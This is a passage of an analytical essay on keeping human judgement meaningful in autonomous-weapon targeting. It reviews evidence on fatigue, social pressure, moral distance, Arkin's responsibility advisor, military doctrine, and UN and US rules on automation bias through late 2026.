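Researchers can test a fatigue sensor by keeping people awake and comparing its readings with hours of sleep and results on a reaction test. They have no similar way to check a sensor meant to detect pressure from a colonel. A racing heart may come from the colonel, the approaching truck or coffee. *Beyond EDA* (2026), a review of stress detection, describes the difficulty of determining whether arousal comes from stress or something else. An analyst who gives in to the pressure may even become calmer because the argument is over.

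Some laboratory tests create social stress, for example by making people speak in public, so a sensor may pick up the strain of being judged. Detecting that strain doesn't show that it changed someone's decision. *Quantifying Mental Stress Using Cardiovascular Responses* adds that examiners and other participants may also cause stress, which makes it harder to tell what a sensor has detected.

Software could look for signs of social pressure in a team's speech or messages instead. It could track who talks, who interrupts, and whether people stop voicing a doubt after a senior officer replies. On the *Vincennes*, it might have detected the petty officer's shouting and the officer who said "possible COMAIR". But an audio recording would have missed Captain Rogers's reply, because he only raised his hand, and the software could have mistaken shouting over the noise of battle for an attempt to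 dominate the team.

Silence is even harder to interpret. An analyst may stop objecting out of fear, because a new image has settled the question, or because radio procedure requires short messages. There is no good basis for trusting software to tell which of these reasons applies, because there is so little research on how operators of autonomous weapons decide.

A more direct method is to have people record a judgement privately before the senior person speaks. Suppose four analysts put the chance that an object is a launcher at 40, 45, 50 and 60 per cent. The colonel then says "That's a launcher", and all four raise their estimates to 85 per cent although the picture hasn't changed. The colonel may have had better intelligence, so the shift doesn't prove undue pressure. But the commander can see that the four new estimates are not independent confirmations, and can ask the colonel for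 the evidence. In a simulator, researchers could randomly vary whether the colonel speaks and measure the effect.

### Privacy, careers and ignored alerts

A heart monitor can reveal illness, drinking or poor sleep as well as fatigue on duty. Soldiers can't easily refuse to wear one if a superior asks, so their consent means less than a civilian volunteer's. They also have reason to fear that the readings could hurt their careers, like pilots who hide symptoms because a doctor's finding could ground them.

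False alerts make this worse. If the hypothetical detector's errors are independent, a fully alert operator has a 72 per cent chance of at least one false alert in twelve hourly checks. But they probably wouldn't be independent, because people's signals differ. Someone with an unusual heartbeat might get false alerts day after day and gain an undeserved reputation as unfit.

Operators would also learn to manipulate the results. They could loosen a sensor, drink coffee before a check or practise the reaction test until it no longer reflected how alert they were. Even honest operators may act differently. *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* (2026) notes that people probably change their behaviour when they know they are being monitored.

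An armed force could reduce these problems by keeping raw readings on the operator's own device, deleting them after the shift, and barring their use in promotion decisions. However, investigators of a mistaken strike might need the deleted readings. Monitoring during training is less contentious. In the US Naval Postgraduate School report *Robotic Autonomous Systems*, Tharrett, Pittaluga and colleagues (2020) recommend measuring when trainees become overloaded and adjusting the training to each person.

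None of this helps if commanders ignore the alerts. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence in the Iran war, and a warning about a tired analyst would be easier to dismiss because it would contain nothing definite about the target. With seven in ten alerts false, a commander who ignored them would usually be right and would get used to ignoring them. A force could agree on a response beforehand, such as having a second analyst check the image, but that check would require a second analyst to be available.

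### Changing the pace of the work

Monitoring also tends to treat the operator as the part of the system that needs fixing. Devitt (2023) observes in *Meaningful Human Command* that researchers usually recommend changing the interface, the division of tasks or the user's mental state, but not the tempo of operations. She proposes moving some decisions to an earlier, calmer time. When the enemy isn't setting the pace, commanders can also slow the work by shortening shifts or limiting how many targets one team reviews in a day.

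Alerts could help them decide where to do this, even if each alert is unreliable. In the example, the detector raises an alert in 13.5 per cent of checks when 5 per cent of operators are impaired, and in 24 per cent when 20 per cent are. Over thousands of checks, planners could see that difference in anonymous totals and shorten the late shift without identifying the tired operators.

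## Should an interface make the consequences of killing feel closer?

Even a rested operator may find it too easy to kill someone who appears only as a shape on a screen. Mary Cummings thought the interface could be part of the cause, and a few engineers have designed software to remind operators what they are about to do and who will be responsible for it. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which volunteers gave real or fake electric shocks. Some comes from military history, surveys of drone crews, and students in a flight simulator. Research on how autonomous weapons affect their users morally and psychologically is sparse, according to *Conscientious Centaurs*.

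### Cummings's moral buffer

The worry is older than computer screens. *Crimes of Dispassion* recounts that the philosopher Günther Anders, writing early in the atomic age, feared that people could act like screws in a machine, contributing to things whose effects they could not see or imagine and would not approve of if they could.

Mary Cummings raised a similar worry about interface design. Her case study (Cummings, 2003) was the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a missile that an operator can redirect in flight with a click. Her article *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) discussed weapons that need a person only when the goal changes, and swarms that would move people even further from the decision.

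In a 2006 paper, Cummings argued that an interface can distance people from the harm they cause by hiding the victim, who may be more than 1,000 miles away, or by looking like a game. If it recommends an action, users may also feel that the computer made the decision. Cummings gives the example of APACHE, a system hospitals use to estimate when treating a very ill patient has become futile. Its designers meant it only for consultation, but an overworked doctor could come to feel that the computer had decided to end life support. The psychologist Albert Bandura had already described how people disengage from their own moral standards, and Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for the object or process that makes this easier.

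Cummings's best-known example is military mission-planning software whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thought the dog could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they were arranging. She considered the defence that it might relieve their stress, but replied that making the task seem fun was the wrong way to do so. The argument is plausible, but she cites no experiment showing that the dog changed planners' decisions. Her evidence about distance comes from obedience experiments and claims about soldiers in battle.

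### What happened as Milgram's victim came closer

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962, an experimenter told participants to give another person, the "learner", a stronger electric shock after each mistake in a memory test, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram (1981) recalled that in the best-known result, 26 of 40 participants gave the highest shock.

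Milgram then varied how close the learner was. The counts below come from *Meta-Milgram*, in which Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked them against his handwritten data sheets.

| Where the learner was | Went to 450 volts | Stopped earlier |
|---|---|---|
| In the next room, pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 | 35% |
| In the next room, with audible protests | 25 of 40 | 37.5% |
| In the same room, a few feet away | 16 of 40 | 60% |
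| Within reach, so that the participant had to force his hand onto a plate | 12 of 40 | 70% |

Cummings writes that 70 per cent of participants refused to give the shocks when they could see the learner, compared with 35 per cent when he was out of contact. The 70 per cent figure appears to come from the version in which participants had to touch him. When he was in the room but not touched, 60 per cent refused to go on to 450 volts, though they had given weaker shocks.

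The corrected figures still support her general point, but they are less useful to a designer than they seem. When participants could hear the learner's protests, only one more person in 40 stopped. Many more stopped when he was in the same room, but that changed several things at once. Participants could see him, he could see them, and he was close enough to be an ally against the experimenter. A video feed gives an operator only the first of these.

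In Milgram's pilot studies, participants could dimly see the learner through silvered glass, somewhat like watching a video feed. They often turned their heads away but went on giving shocks. One participant said they hadn't wanted to see the consequences of what they had done.

Other versions of the experiment are more like a chain of targeting decisions. In one, the participant only read out the questions and somebody else gave the shocks, which is much like an image analyst's position, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. When participants chose the shock level themselves, only one of 40 went to 450 volts. Across 21 versions, Haslam and colleagues found that the experimenter's characteristics explained about as much of the variation in obedience as the participant's relation to the learner did.

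These results have well-known weaknesses. The groups were small, many participants seem to have doubted the set-up, and the experimenter often departed from his script. Milgram also designed new versions as he went along, so they differed in more than distance. Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb tried to isolate distance by randomly assigning 160 people to four conditions. According to Medical Xpress (2024), people were more obedient when the authority was physically close. If that holds in a command post, a colonel at the next desk could cancel the effect of an interface that makes the victim feel closer.

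### Grossman's claim about killing at close range

Cummings also relies on Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who argued in *On Killing* (1995) that people strongly resist killing at close range. He plotted this resistance as highest in hand-to-hand fighting, lower with rifles, and lowest for bombers and artillery. Video screens and thermal sights add what he called mechanical distance. According to Cummings, Grossman reported virtually no cases of soldiers refusing to fire from far away, but significant numbers of refusals in hand-to-hand combat.

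Grossman's case for a natural resistance to killing relies heavily on S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian who claimed that at most a quarter of US infantrymen fired their weapons in Second World War battles. The historian Roger Spiller later concluded that Marshall had probably invented the systematic data behind this figure. Another historian, Robert Engen, studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers completed during the war and found little sign of widespread refusal to fire. In *Close-Combat Ethical Lethality Development*, Cotting (2022) wrote that most military training assumes a natural aversion to killing, but that nobody has yet produced empirical evidence for it.

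Distance could make killing easier even if Marshall was wrong, but the situations on Grossman's curve differ in many ways besides distance. Artillery crews work together under an officer's supervision and seldom see whom they hit, while a soldier with a bayonet faces someone who may kill him first. If gunners rarely refuse to fire, the reason may be the officer's presence rather than the distance, as Milgram's results would suggest.

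### Drone crews who watch their targets

A drone crew in Nevada may watch a man for days, see his children, and keep the camera on the site after the missile hits, even though distance alone would put the crew at the end of Grossman's curve where killing is easiest. In 2014, the Air Force psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported that 4.3 per cent of the more than 1,000 US drone operators they surveyed described symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. They noted that this was lower than the 10 to 18 per cent typical of personnel returning from deployment. In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of US Air Force drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age, they found that the two groups received mental-health diagnoses at about the same rate.

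Both studies may understate the problem, since aircrew have career reasons to hide symptoms. Drone crews also work long and irregular shifts, so the studies don't isolate the effect of watching people die. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that killing through a screen is painless for the crew.

They don't refute Cummings, though, because someone who finds it easy to fire can still find it hard to live with afterwards. In Milgram's experiments, the people who obeyed to the end said they had felt slightly more tense than those who stopped. A close view doesn't guarantee restraint either. The drone crew at Uruzgan watched the convoy for hours before the strike.

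### Acting under orders

In an experiment published in 2016, the psychologist Emilie Caspar and colleagues studied whether following orders weakens people's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling an action and its result. Volunteers could earn a little money by giving another volunteer a real, mildly painful shock. Sometimes they chose freely whether to do it, and sometimes an experimenter told them which key to press. A tone followed each key press after a fraction of a second, and the volunteers estimated the length of the gap. People tend to judge such gaps as shorter when they act voluntarily. The volunteers judged the gaps as longer under orders than when they chose freely, which the researchers interpreted as a weaker sense of agency.

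In 2020, Caspar and colleagues published a similar study of people with military experience. Junior cadets and people who had served only as privates showed a reduced sense of agency even when they chose freely, while trained officers showed a stronger one. This might mean that officer training helps people feel responsible for what they do. But the researchers didn't follow the same people through training, so those who became officers may have differed from the start. Other researchers dispute whether estimates of a time gap measure agency at all.

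If the interpretation is right, a display has a limited effect on this part of the problem, because a picture of the victim doesn't change the fact that someone gave an order. Designers can at least avoid making a request for approval look like an order. The prompt "strike ready, confirm" suggests that somebody has already made the decision. Offering "approve" and "hold" as equal choices would present the decision as the commander's own.

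### Having to explain a decision

Holding operators accountable may work better than making the consequences of killing feel closer. In one experiment that Cummings cites, 39 of 40 people followed wrong automated instructions although they could have checked them. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability as a remedy by telling some participants in a simulated flight that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. According to Cummings, more accountable participants followed fewer wrong instructions, missed fewer events that the automation had failed to flag, and did better overall. Skitka and colleagues attributed the benefit to being accountable for overall performance or for accurate decisions.

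This is the best evidence in this area that a simple change can reduce automation bias, and the change didn't involve images of victims. But the participants were students, and no lives were at stake. They also knew that the researchers would judge their answers by accuracy. In a war, operators may expect their superiors or the public to want something other than accuracy.

In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz tested what the public might want by asking 720 online participants about a missile strike on terrorists preparing a suicide bombing. Commanders have approved the strike, but a child has entered the blast zone. When the pilot was human, 15 per cent thought launching was morally wrong and 26 per cent thought cancelling was. In a later study by the same team, people blamed the pilot over 20 points more, on a 100-point scale, for cancelling than for launching. The gap fell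 to 8.5 points when the commanders had explicitly given the pilot full authority to decide, but this change was just short of statistical significance.

The terrorists in the story are certainly guilty, which real intelligence can rarely establish, so the story is weak evidence of how people would judge an ordinary strike. But it suggests that worrying about blame might make an operator more willing to fire. Designers therefore need to make clear to operators that they will have to explain how well the evidence supported their decision, whether or not they fire.

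Cummings also suggested involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people in groups tend to make less effort and may feel less responsible. But that would also remove people who might object. In another version of Milgram's experiment, two people posing as participants defied the experimenter, and only four of the 40 real participants then went on to the highest shock.

### Arkin's responsibility advisor

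Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to make operators accept responsibility explicitly. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a "responsibility advisor" for robots that can attack on their own. It works alongside an "ethical governor", software meant to block any attack that would break the laws of war or that the mission's rules don't require.

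Before a mission, the operator enters a name, a military number and the date of their latest training. The operator then chooses a mission that a commander has already authorised and reads in plain language what the robot must attack. Each explanation is meant to cover why the attack is militarily necessary, how the system identifies a combatant, and how it decides what level of force is proportionate. Next, the operator sees news stories about similar cases and the relevant laws. The operator then reads any prohibitions that have changed since their training and, on the last screen, types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

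In the design, the operator ticks a box for every obligation, but in the prototype they click "next", which they can do without reading the obligations.

During the mission, a person can reverse the governor's decision.

| Governor's setting | Does someone override it? | Result | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't fire | No | The weapon cannot fire | Nobody |
| Don't fire | Yes | The weapon can fire | Two authorised people |
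| Fire | No | The weapon can fire | Nobody |
| Fire | Yes | The weapon cannot fire | One operator, immediately |

An operator who wants the weapon to fire against the governor's setting has to read an explanation of each rule the attack would break and tick it off. A second authorised person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must also approve, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues say it may be wiser to leave this override out. Stopping an attack requires no explanation, and Communications of the ACM quotes Arkin comparing the stop control to "a big red button".

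Making it harder to fire than to stop is sensible, but the logic behind the table has a flaw. The override uses an exclusive-or function, which reverses whatever the governor has set. Suppose an operator stops an attack on the truck, and the governor then switches to "don't fire" because a child has appeared. If the override is still on, it reverses that setting too, and the weapon can fire. The two-person rule might catch the error. A safer rule would let the weapon fire only if the governor allows it and nobody has pressed stop.

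Another, subtler problem with the stop is that the design calls for showing operators the obligations they are neglecting when they stop an attack, and operators who already expect blame for holding fire don't need that reminder.

The researchers tested the prototype on two scenarios, with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. One involved Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the other was based on video of an Apache helicopter attacking a wounded man. The advisor showed the right rules in both, but this doesn't show that the rules would change anyone's mind. The researchers said they were still running experiments on whether the advisor made users follow the laws of war more closely. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to the US Army, says only that the team had prototyped and demonstrated the advisor. Neither document gives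 results from soldiers or other independent users.

Most of the advisor's questions also come too early, because an operator who accepts the rules in the morning has not yet seen the truck or the child. Kiernan, in *Human Factors Considerations in Autonomous Lethal Unmanned Aerial Systems*, suggests that an armed drone should alert its operator when it faces a moral choice and explain its reasoning. In Arkin's design, if an operator controls the weapon directly and firing would break a rule, the first pull of the trigger brings up a warning and only the second fires the weapon.

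### Live images and archive photographs

Arkin's advisor mainly makes people aware of rules and responsibility. A designer who wanted to make the victims feel closer could show how many people are at the compound now, where they are, and how far the blast would reach. Or the designer could add something meant to affect the operator emotionally, such as a photograph of a child killed in an earlier strike.

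The live picture is evidence about this decision, but the archive photograph would look the same whether the truck carried a launcher or drainpipes, so it can only change how willing the operator is to fire. If a disturbing photograph in the earlier signal-detection example made operators more cautious by the same amount that the warning made them less cautious, they would wrongly label about 6 unarmed people as armed instead of 18, but would find only about 6 of the 10 armed people instead of 8. Many people would accept that trade, but a commander who wants more caution can openly ask for stronger evidence instead of upsetting operators until they demand it themselves.

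Vivid images can also make operators more willing to approve a strike. A headquarters that wanted faster approvals could show them footage of people killed by rockets. Even an accurate live feed may be one-sided, because it shows a child beside a truck but not the people at risk if the truck reaches a town. A fair display would present both risks in the same form, for example as numerical estimates with their uncertainty.

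Nobody appears to have tested how such images affect real strike decisions. Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments can't show what difference their pictures of children and strike damage made, because every group saw them. Distress might make operators check more carefully, or it might make them look away, as it did in Milgram's pilot studies, and so miss a child. Until someone tests this, designers have better grounds for showing live details of the people at risk than for adding pictures meant to disturb. They can remove the cartoon dog now, since an ordinary help button would do the same job.

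### A signature without control

An acknowledgement screen can also place responsibility on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest person may take the blame even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers.

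Arkin and colleagues were answering the opposite worry, raised by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous robot did. They replied that people could explicitly accept responsibility beforehand, which does prevent everyone from denying it later. But typing a name doesn't give the operator any more control, and the operator didn't write the rules or translate them into code. Arkin and colleagues accept that the people who did are also responsible, but only the operator has to enter a name on the last screen.

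Many people would probably blame the operator even without a signed screen. In an online survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public, Arkin found that respondents held a soldier more responsible than anyone else for lethal errors by a robot under the soldier's control. They blamed the robot's designer 31 per cent less for those errors than for errors by an autonomous robot. A signature would make it easier still to stop the inquiry at the operator. If the Patriot crew of 2003 had signed such a screen, they would have accepted responsibility for missile criteria they could not see. By Douer and Meyer's measure, an operator who always follows the machine's advice contributes nothing to the outcome, but the signature would not show this.

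Operators could instead confirm only what they know and can change. The commander might confirm that they saw the truck's load from two sides and checked for people nearby. The database entry would show who last checked it, and the software's threshold would show who set it. A commander who couldn't truthfully confirm one of the checks would then have a specific reason to hold fire, and investigators would have more than one name to start from.

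## What must training, organisation and law add?

A commander who finds a specific reason to hold fire needs time to check it, information that could settle the doubt, and the authority to refuse. A screen can provide some of the information, but the rest depends on how an armed force trains and organises its people, and on what the law requires. The evidence here comes mostly from accidents, official documents and expert argument, plus a few laboratory experiments, and none of it comes from tests with operators of autonomous weapons.

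Awareness is useless to people who have no time to act on it. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a self-driving car that suddenly hands a difficult traffic situation to the person inside. That person may see the danger and is formally in charge, but can't do anything about it.

Having a second analyst check every target may require fewer staff than it seems. At the rate the Pentagon reported for the Iran war, about 340 targets a day, a 20-minute check of each would take about 114 hours, or 14 eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for a force whose targeting system has over 100,000 users. If commanders leave out the check, it is more likely because they don't want to wait 20 minutes than because they lack staff.

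It is harder to give crew members the authority to act on their doubts. US military law presumes that an order is lawful, so a crew member who merely suspects a mistake has weak grounds for refusing it. A force could let anyone involved in the decision call for a pause, which only a named officer could end, and that officer would have to record the reason. On the *Vincennes*, such a rule might have led someone to follow up the report of a possible airliner.

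### How the US Army and Navy use similar automation

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can both track aircraft and missiles and fire at them automatically, but the services have taught their crews to rely on the automation to different degrees. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human.

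A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 on Patriot's performance in Iraq. Like the RAF board, it found that crews learned to trust the software, but it thought that heavy missile attacks required a largely automatic procedure. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot crews for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that their training relied too much on set drills.

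The Navy makes more of the judgements in advance. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who visited the Aegis training centre for his book *Army of None* (2018), describes how crews write "doctrine statements", rules that set which objects the computer may engage and how much a person must do first. Crews test these rules and choose among them to suit the threat. They reserve the most automatic settings for attacks that people could not handle unaided.

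The comparison suggests that training and doctrine can change how much people rely on a machine, but it isn't an experiment. Patriot batteries often face ballistic missiles, which leave crews less time than most aircraft do, and the services differ in their personnel, ranks and threats. The *Vincennes* also used Aegis, and its crew relied too much on one another's reports.

The Navy's approach failed again a month after CSET published the study. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected. In a report released a year later, Navy investigators criticised a lack of "forceful backup", among other things. Forceful backup means that colleagues press a concern until someone deals with it. A military that puts people in charge of the machine also has to train them to contradict each other.

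Some experimental evidence supports teaching people to expect mistakes from machines. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen a few wrong diagnoses in training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly than the others, but the training did not eliminate the risk of following wrong advice. The sample was small and civilian, but the method would be easy to copy in a targeting simulator. Showing people a machine's mistakes might also work better than describing the machine to them, since the West Point cadets responded to the label "well tested" even when it meant nothing.

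### Control spread over people and time

Training the crew does little about a mistake that someone else made weeks earlier. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that no single person makes the moral decision in a military operation. They cite an analysis that divides the chain of decisions into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself. At each stage, someone adjusts or narrows what others decided before.

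Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise during it. Prior control leaves more time to think but relies on older information. Real-time control can use the latest information, if it reaches the operator, but may leave no time to think. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes.

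Van Diggelen and colleagues also hold that a machine may carry out a moral decision but must not make one. A guided torpedo passes this test, because people decided what to attack when they launched it. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a type of ship by its sound is a less clear case, and an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is less clear still. They accept that where the boundary lies is a matter of expert judgement.

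This view exposes influences that a screen in the command post would miss. It treats the engineer who set the software's threshold and the analyst who last updated the database as part of the control of the strike, so an armed force has a reason to ask what influenced them too. But it doesn't reveal whether either was tired or under pressure.

The chapter is a design proposal, and its case study involved soldiers and robots in search and rescue rather than targeting. Van Diggelen and colleagues also expect control to improve as people become familiar with a system and learn to predict it. That is plausible, but people who have seen a system succeed for months may stop checking it.

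### Advance control directives

Kate Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous weapons, which relies almost entirely on prior control. People with the proper authority would decide before a mission what the weapon may do, much as patients use an advance care directive to record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. These decision-makers would consult experts and work without time pressure, because people can't speed up careful moral reasoning the way they can a drill.

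They would also need to know the system from its development, exercises and trials. A simulator could slow down a fast cyber defence so that they could work through each of its decisions, or speed up an undersea patrol in which little happens. Devitt does not specify the legal or ethical limits a directive should contain.

For the invented truck strike, a directive might let a drone attack launchers within a certain two-kilometre square between two and four in the morning, if two kinds of sensor agree and the database lists no school within 200 metres. The table shows how this directive would affect the influences on the decision.

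| Influence | What deciding earlier would improve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | Nobody has to decide in ten seconds | A deadline for finishing the directive |
| Fatigue | Planners can rest and return to a problem | Planning staff get tired too |
| Expectation | Planners have time to list other explanations | A wrong assumption now governs every attack under the directive |
| Pressure from a superior | Objectors have time to prepare a case | The superior may chair the meeting |
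| Machine advice | Planners can compare many simulated results | The simulator may share the weapon's errors |
| Distance from the target | Very little | The planners may never see the people at risk |

Deciding earlier therefore removes much of the haste, but expectation and social pressure mostly move to the earlier meeting. The Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles were set in advance, and they were too broad even though the programmers had more time than the crew.

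The information behind a directive also goes out of date. If there is a 5 per cent chance each hour that civilians will move into the square, the chance that they have moved in is 26 per cent after six hours and 46 per cent after twelve. A directive would therefore need an expiry time, and someone should check the area again before the weapon starts operating.

Medicine's experience with advance directives is discouraging. In a 2004 article, Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued that living wills had largely failed, partly because people can't predict what they will want in situations they have never faced, and partly because the document often doesn't reach the person making the decision. The analogy is also morally imperfect, because military planners would be accepting risks on behalf of people who never agreed to them, whereas patients decide about their own bodies.

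### Red teams and civilian-harm staff

Planning ahead gives people time to object, but someone still has to raise the objection. A red team is a group whose job is to challenge a plan or an interpretation, and the Air Force inspector general recommended using one after the Kabul strike. Civilian-harm staff bring facts that the targeting staff may lack, such as when a school opens or which hospital depends on a power line. If a red team asks whether the truck could be carrying drainpipes, a civilian-harm adviser might know that the compound is a building site.

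The US Department of Defense's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022 set eleven objectives, one of which was to reduce the misidentification of targets. It treated cognitive biases, including confirmation bias, as a cause of misidentification that commands had to address. The plan called for red teams to challenge assumptions in targeting, teams to advise commanders on the civilian environment, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect and spread lessons. A Pentagon instruction of December 2023 made much of the plan standing policy.

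Little of this looks secure in late 2026. In early 2025, the press reported that the Pentagon, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, intended to close the centre and the policy office behind the programme. Congress created the centre by law, so the Pentagon can cut its staff but can't abolish it without new legislation. It is unclear whether any command still uses the measures against cognitive bias.

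Even a well-staffed red team may have limited effect if everyone knows that its members' job is to object. In a laboratory experiment that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, groups produced more and better ideas when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. This suggests letting the red team study the video before it reads the target file, so that any disagreement is more likely to be sincere. The commander whose plans the team challenges should not write its members' performance reviews.

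### What the law requires in case of doubt

The law of war already gives weight to doubts that reach a commander. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. When in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they must treat the person as one, and a similar presumption protects buildings such as schools. The United States has not joined the protocol, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual* to state that its forces must presume people and objects to be protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

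A display that shows "analyst disagrees" helps a commander think and creates a record that the commander knew about the doubt. That record gives the commander a good reason to check, but it may also tempt a headquarters to keep doubts off the screen, so a force would need rules about who may remove them.

### Directive 3000.09 and the Political Declaration

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon rewrote in January 2023. It requires that designs allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". As in the 2012 version, interfaces must be readily understandable. They must also give operators feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Training and doctrine must help operators and commanders understand what the system can and can't do in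 realistic conditions.

The directive imposes no separate duty on automation bias. It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Maven is software that helps people decide what to attack, not a weapon, so the directive does not directly govern it.

The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) applies more widely, to military AI in general, including decision-support systems. States that endorse it agree that they should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits, to make judgements that fit the context, and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it isn't legally binding and doesn't require evidence that the training works.

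The European Union's AI Act, a civilian law, comes closer to requiring that an influence be visible. Companies that provide high-risk systems will have to enable the people who oversee those systems to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the output too much. The act exempts systems that states use exclusively for military purposes. A company could satisfy such a duty with a warning notice, which does little for an operator who can't check the output or refuse it.

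### The UN text

States have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new measure. The convention's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) worked from a draft that its chair kept revising. The May 2025 version called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. By December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had separate clauses on training, automation bias and bias in data.

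The wording was weak even then, because the section containing such safeguards opened with "in addition to their legal obligations", which implied that the safeguards were something less than legal obligations. *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots' statement to the March talks, asked states to delete the phrase.

The July 2026 draft also included duties to test weapons in realistic and variable conditions and to make them adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called these duties essential to meaningful human control. Much of this was still in place when the talks reached their last week. One delegation supported provisions "tackling unintentional bias and the automation bias", according to a United Nations transcript. When the chair circulated a new draft on 3 September, Armenia welcomed its safeguards on reliability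 and bias, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

The group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of that week. At a meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among those that weakened the text. The final version still required human control and judgement, but lost its references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch doesn't list the clause on automation bias among the cuts, so it may have survived.

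Two of the cuts would particularly affect operators' awareness. One leaves a duty that applies only once a weapon is in use, but engineers decide what its interface shows earlier, during design and development. The other removes traceability, so the text no longer gives states a reason to keep records that would show a commander how a description changed from "possible child" to "military-aged male".

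Governments also disagree about what the remaining words require. SIPRI reports that the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" received particular attention in the 2025 talks. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". Shortly before the group adopted the report, Türkiye referred to its wording as "control and human judgment", which puts "human" before only "judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye also said that these references set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. Russia told the later meeting that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

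### The November 2026 review conference

The final report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Governments gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity.

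Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to a Reuters account relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In October, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. The CCW works by consensus, so even a majority that large can't force an outcome there. Until at least 2028, therefore, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is likely to require states to address automation bias.

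### Duties beyond automation bias

If the automation-bias clause became law, it would cover only one kind of influence, people's excessive trust in machines. It might have helped the Patriot crew, but not the people watching the convoy at Uruzgan, who misled one another. The table groups the influences by the documents that deal with them.

| Influence | Where a duty appears |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | The Political Declaration and the UN drafts |
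| Bias in the software or its data | The Political Declaration and the UN drafts |
| Confirmation bias | The US action plan of 2022, whose future is uncertain |
| Fatigue | General rules on duty hours, not the rules on autonomous weapons |
| Pressure from superiors or colleagues | No specific duty, though soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders |

Diplomats' narrow focus on automation bias leaves out influences such as a colonel's impatience, which can affect every attack an autonomous weapon makes after someone approves its limits. The focus is understandable, because diplomats are writing rules for a type of weapon and automation bias plainly concerns machines, whereas an impatient colonel would be a problem with any weapon.

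A law could require procedures that investigators can check. For example, it could require analysts to record their estimates before a superior speaks, commanders to name whoever set a deadline, and objections to stay attached to the target's file. It can't sensibly order people to be unbiased, since nobody could check whether they had obeyed. These duties would apply whether misleading advice came from software or a person.

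### Schwarz's objection and limits set beforehand

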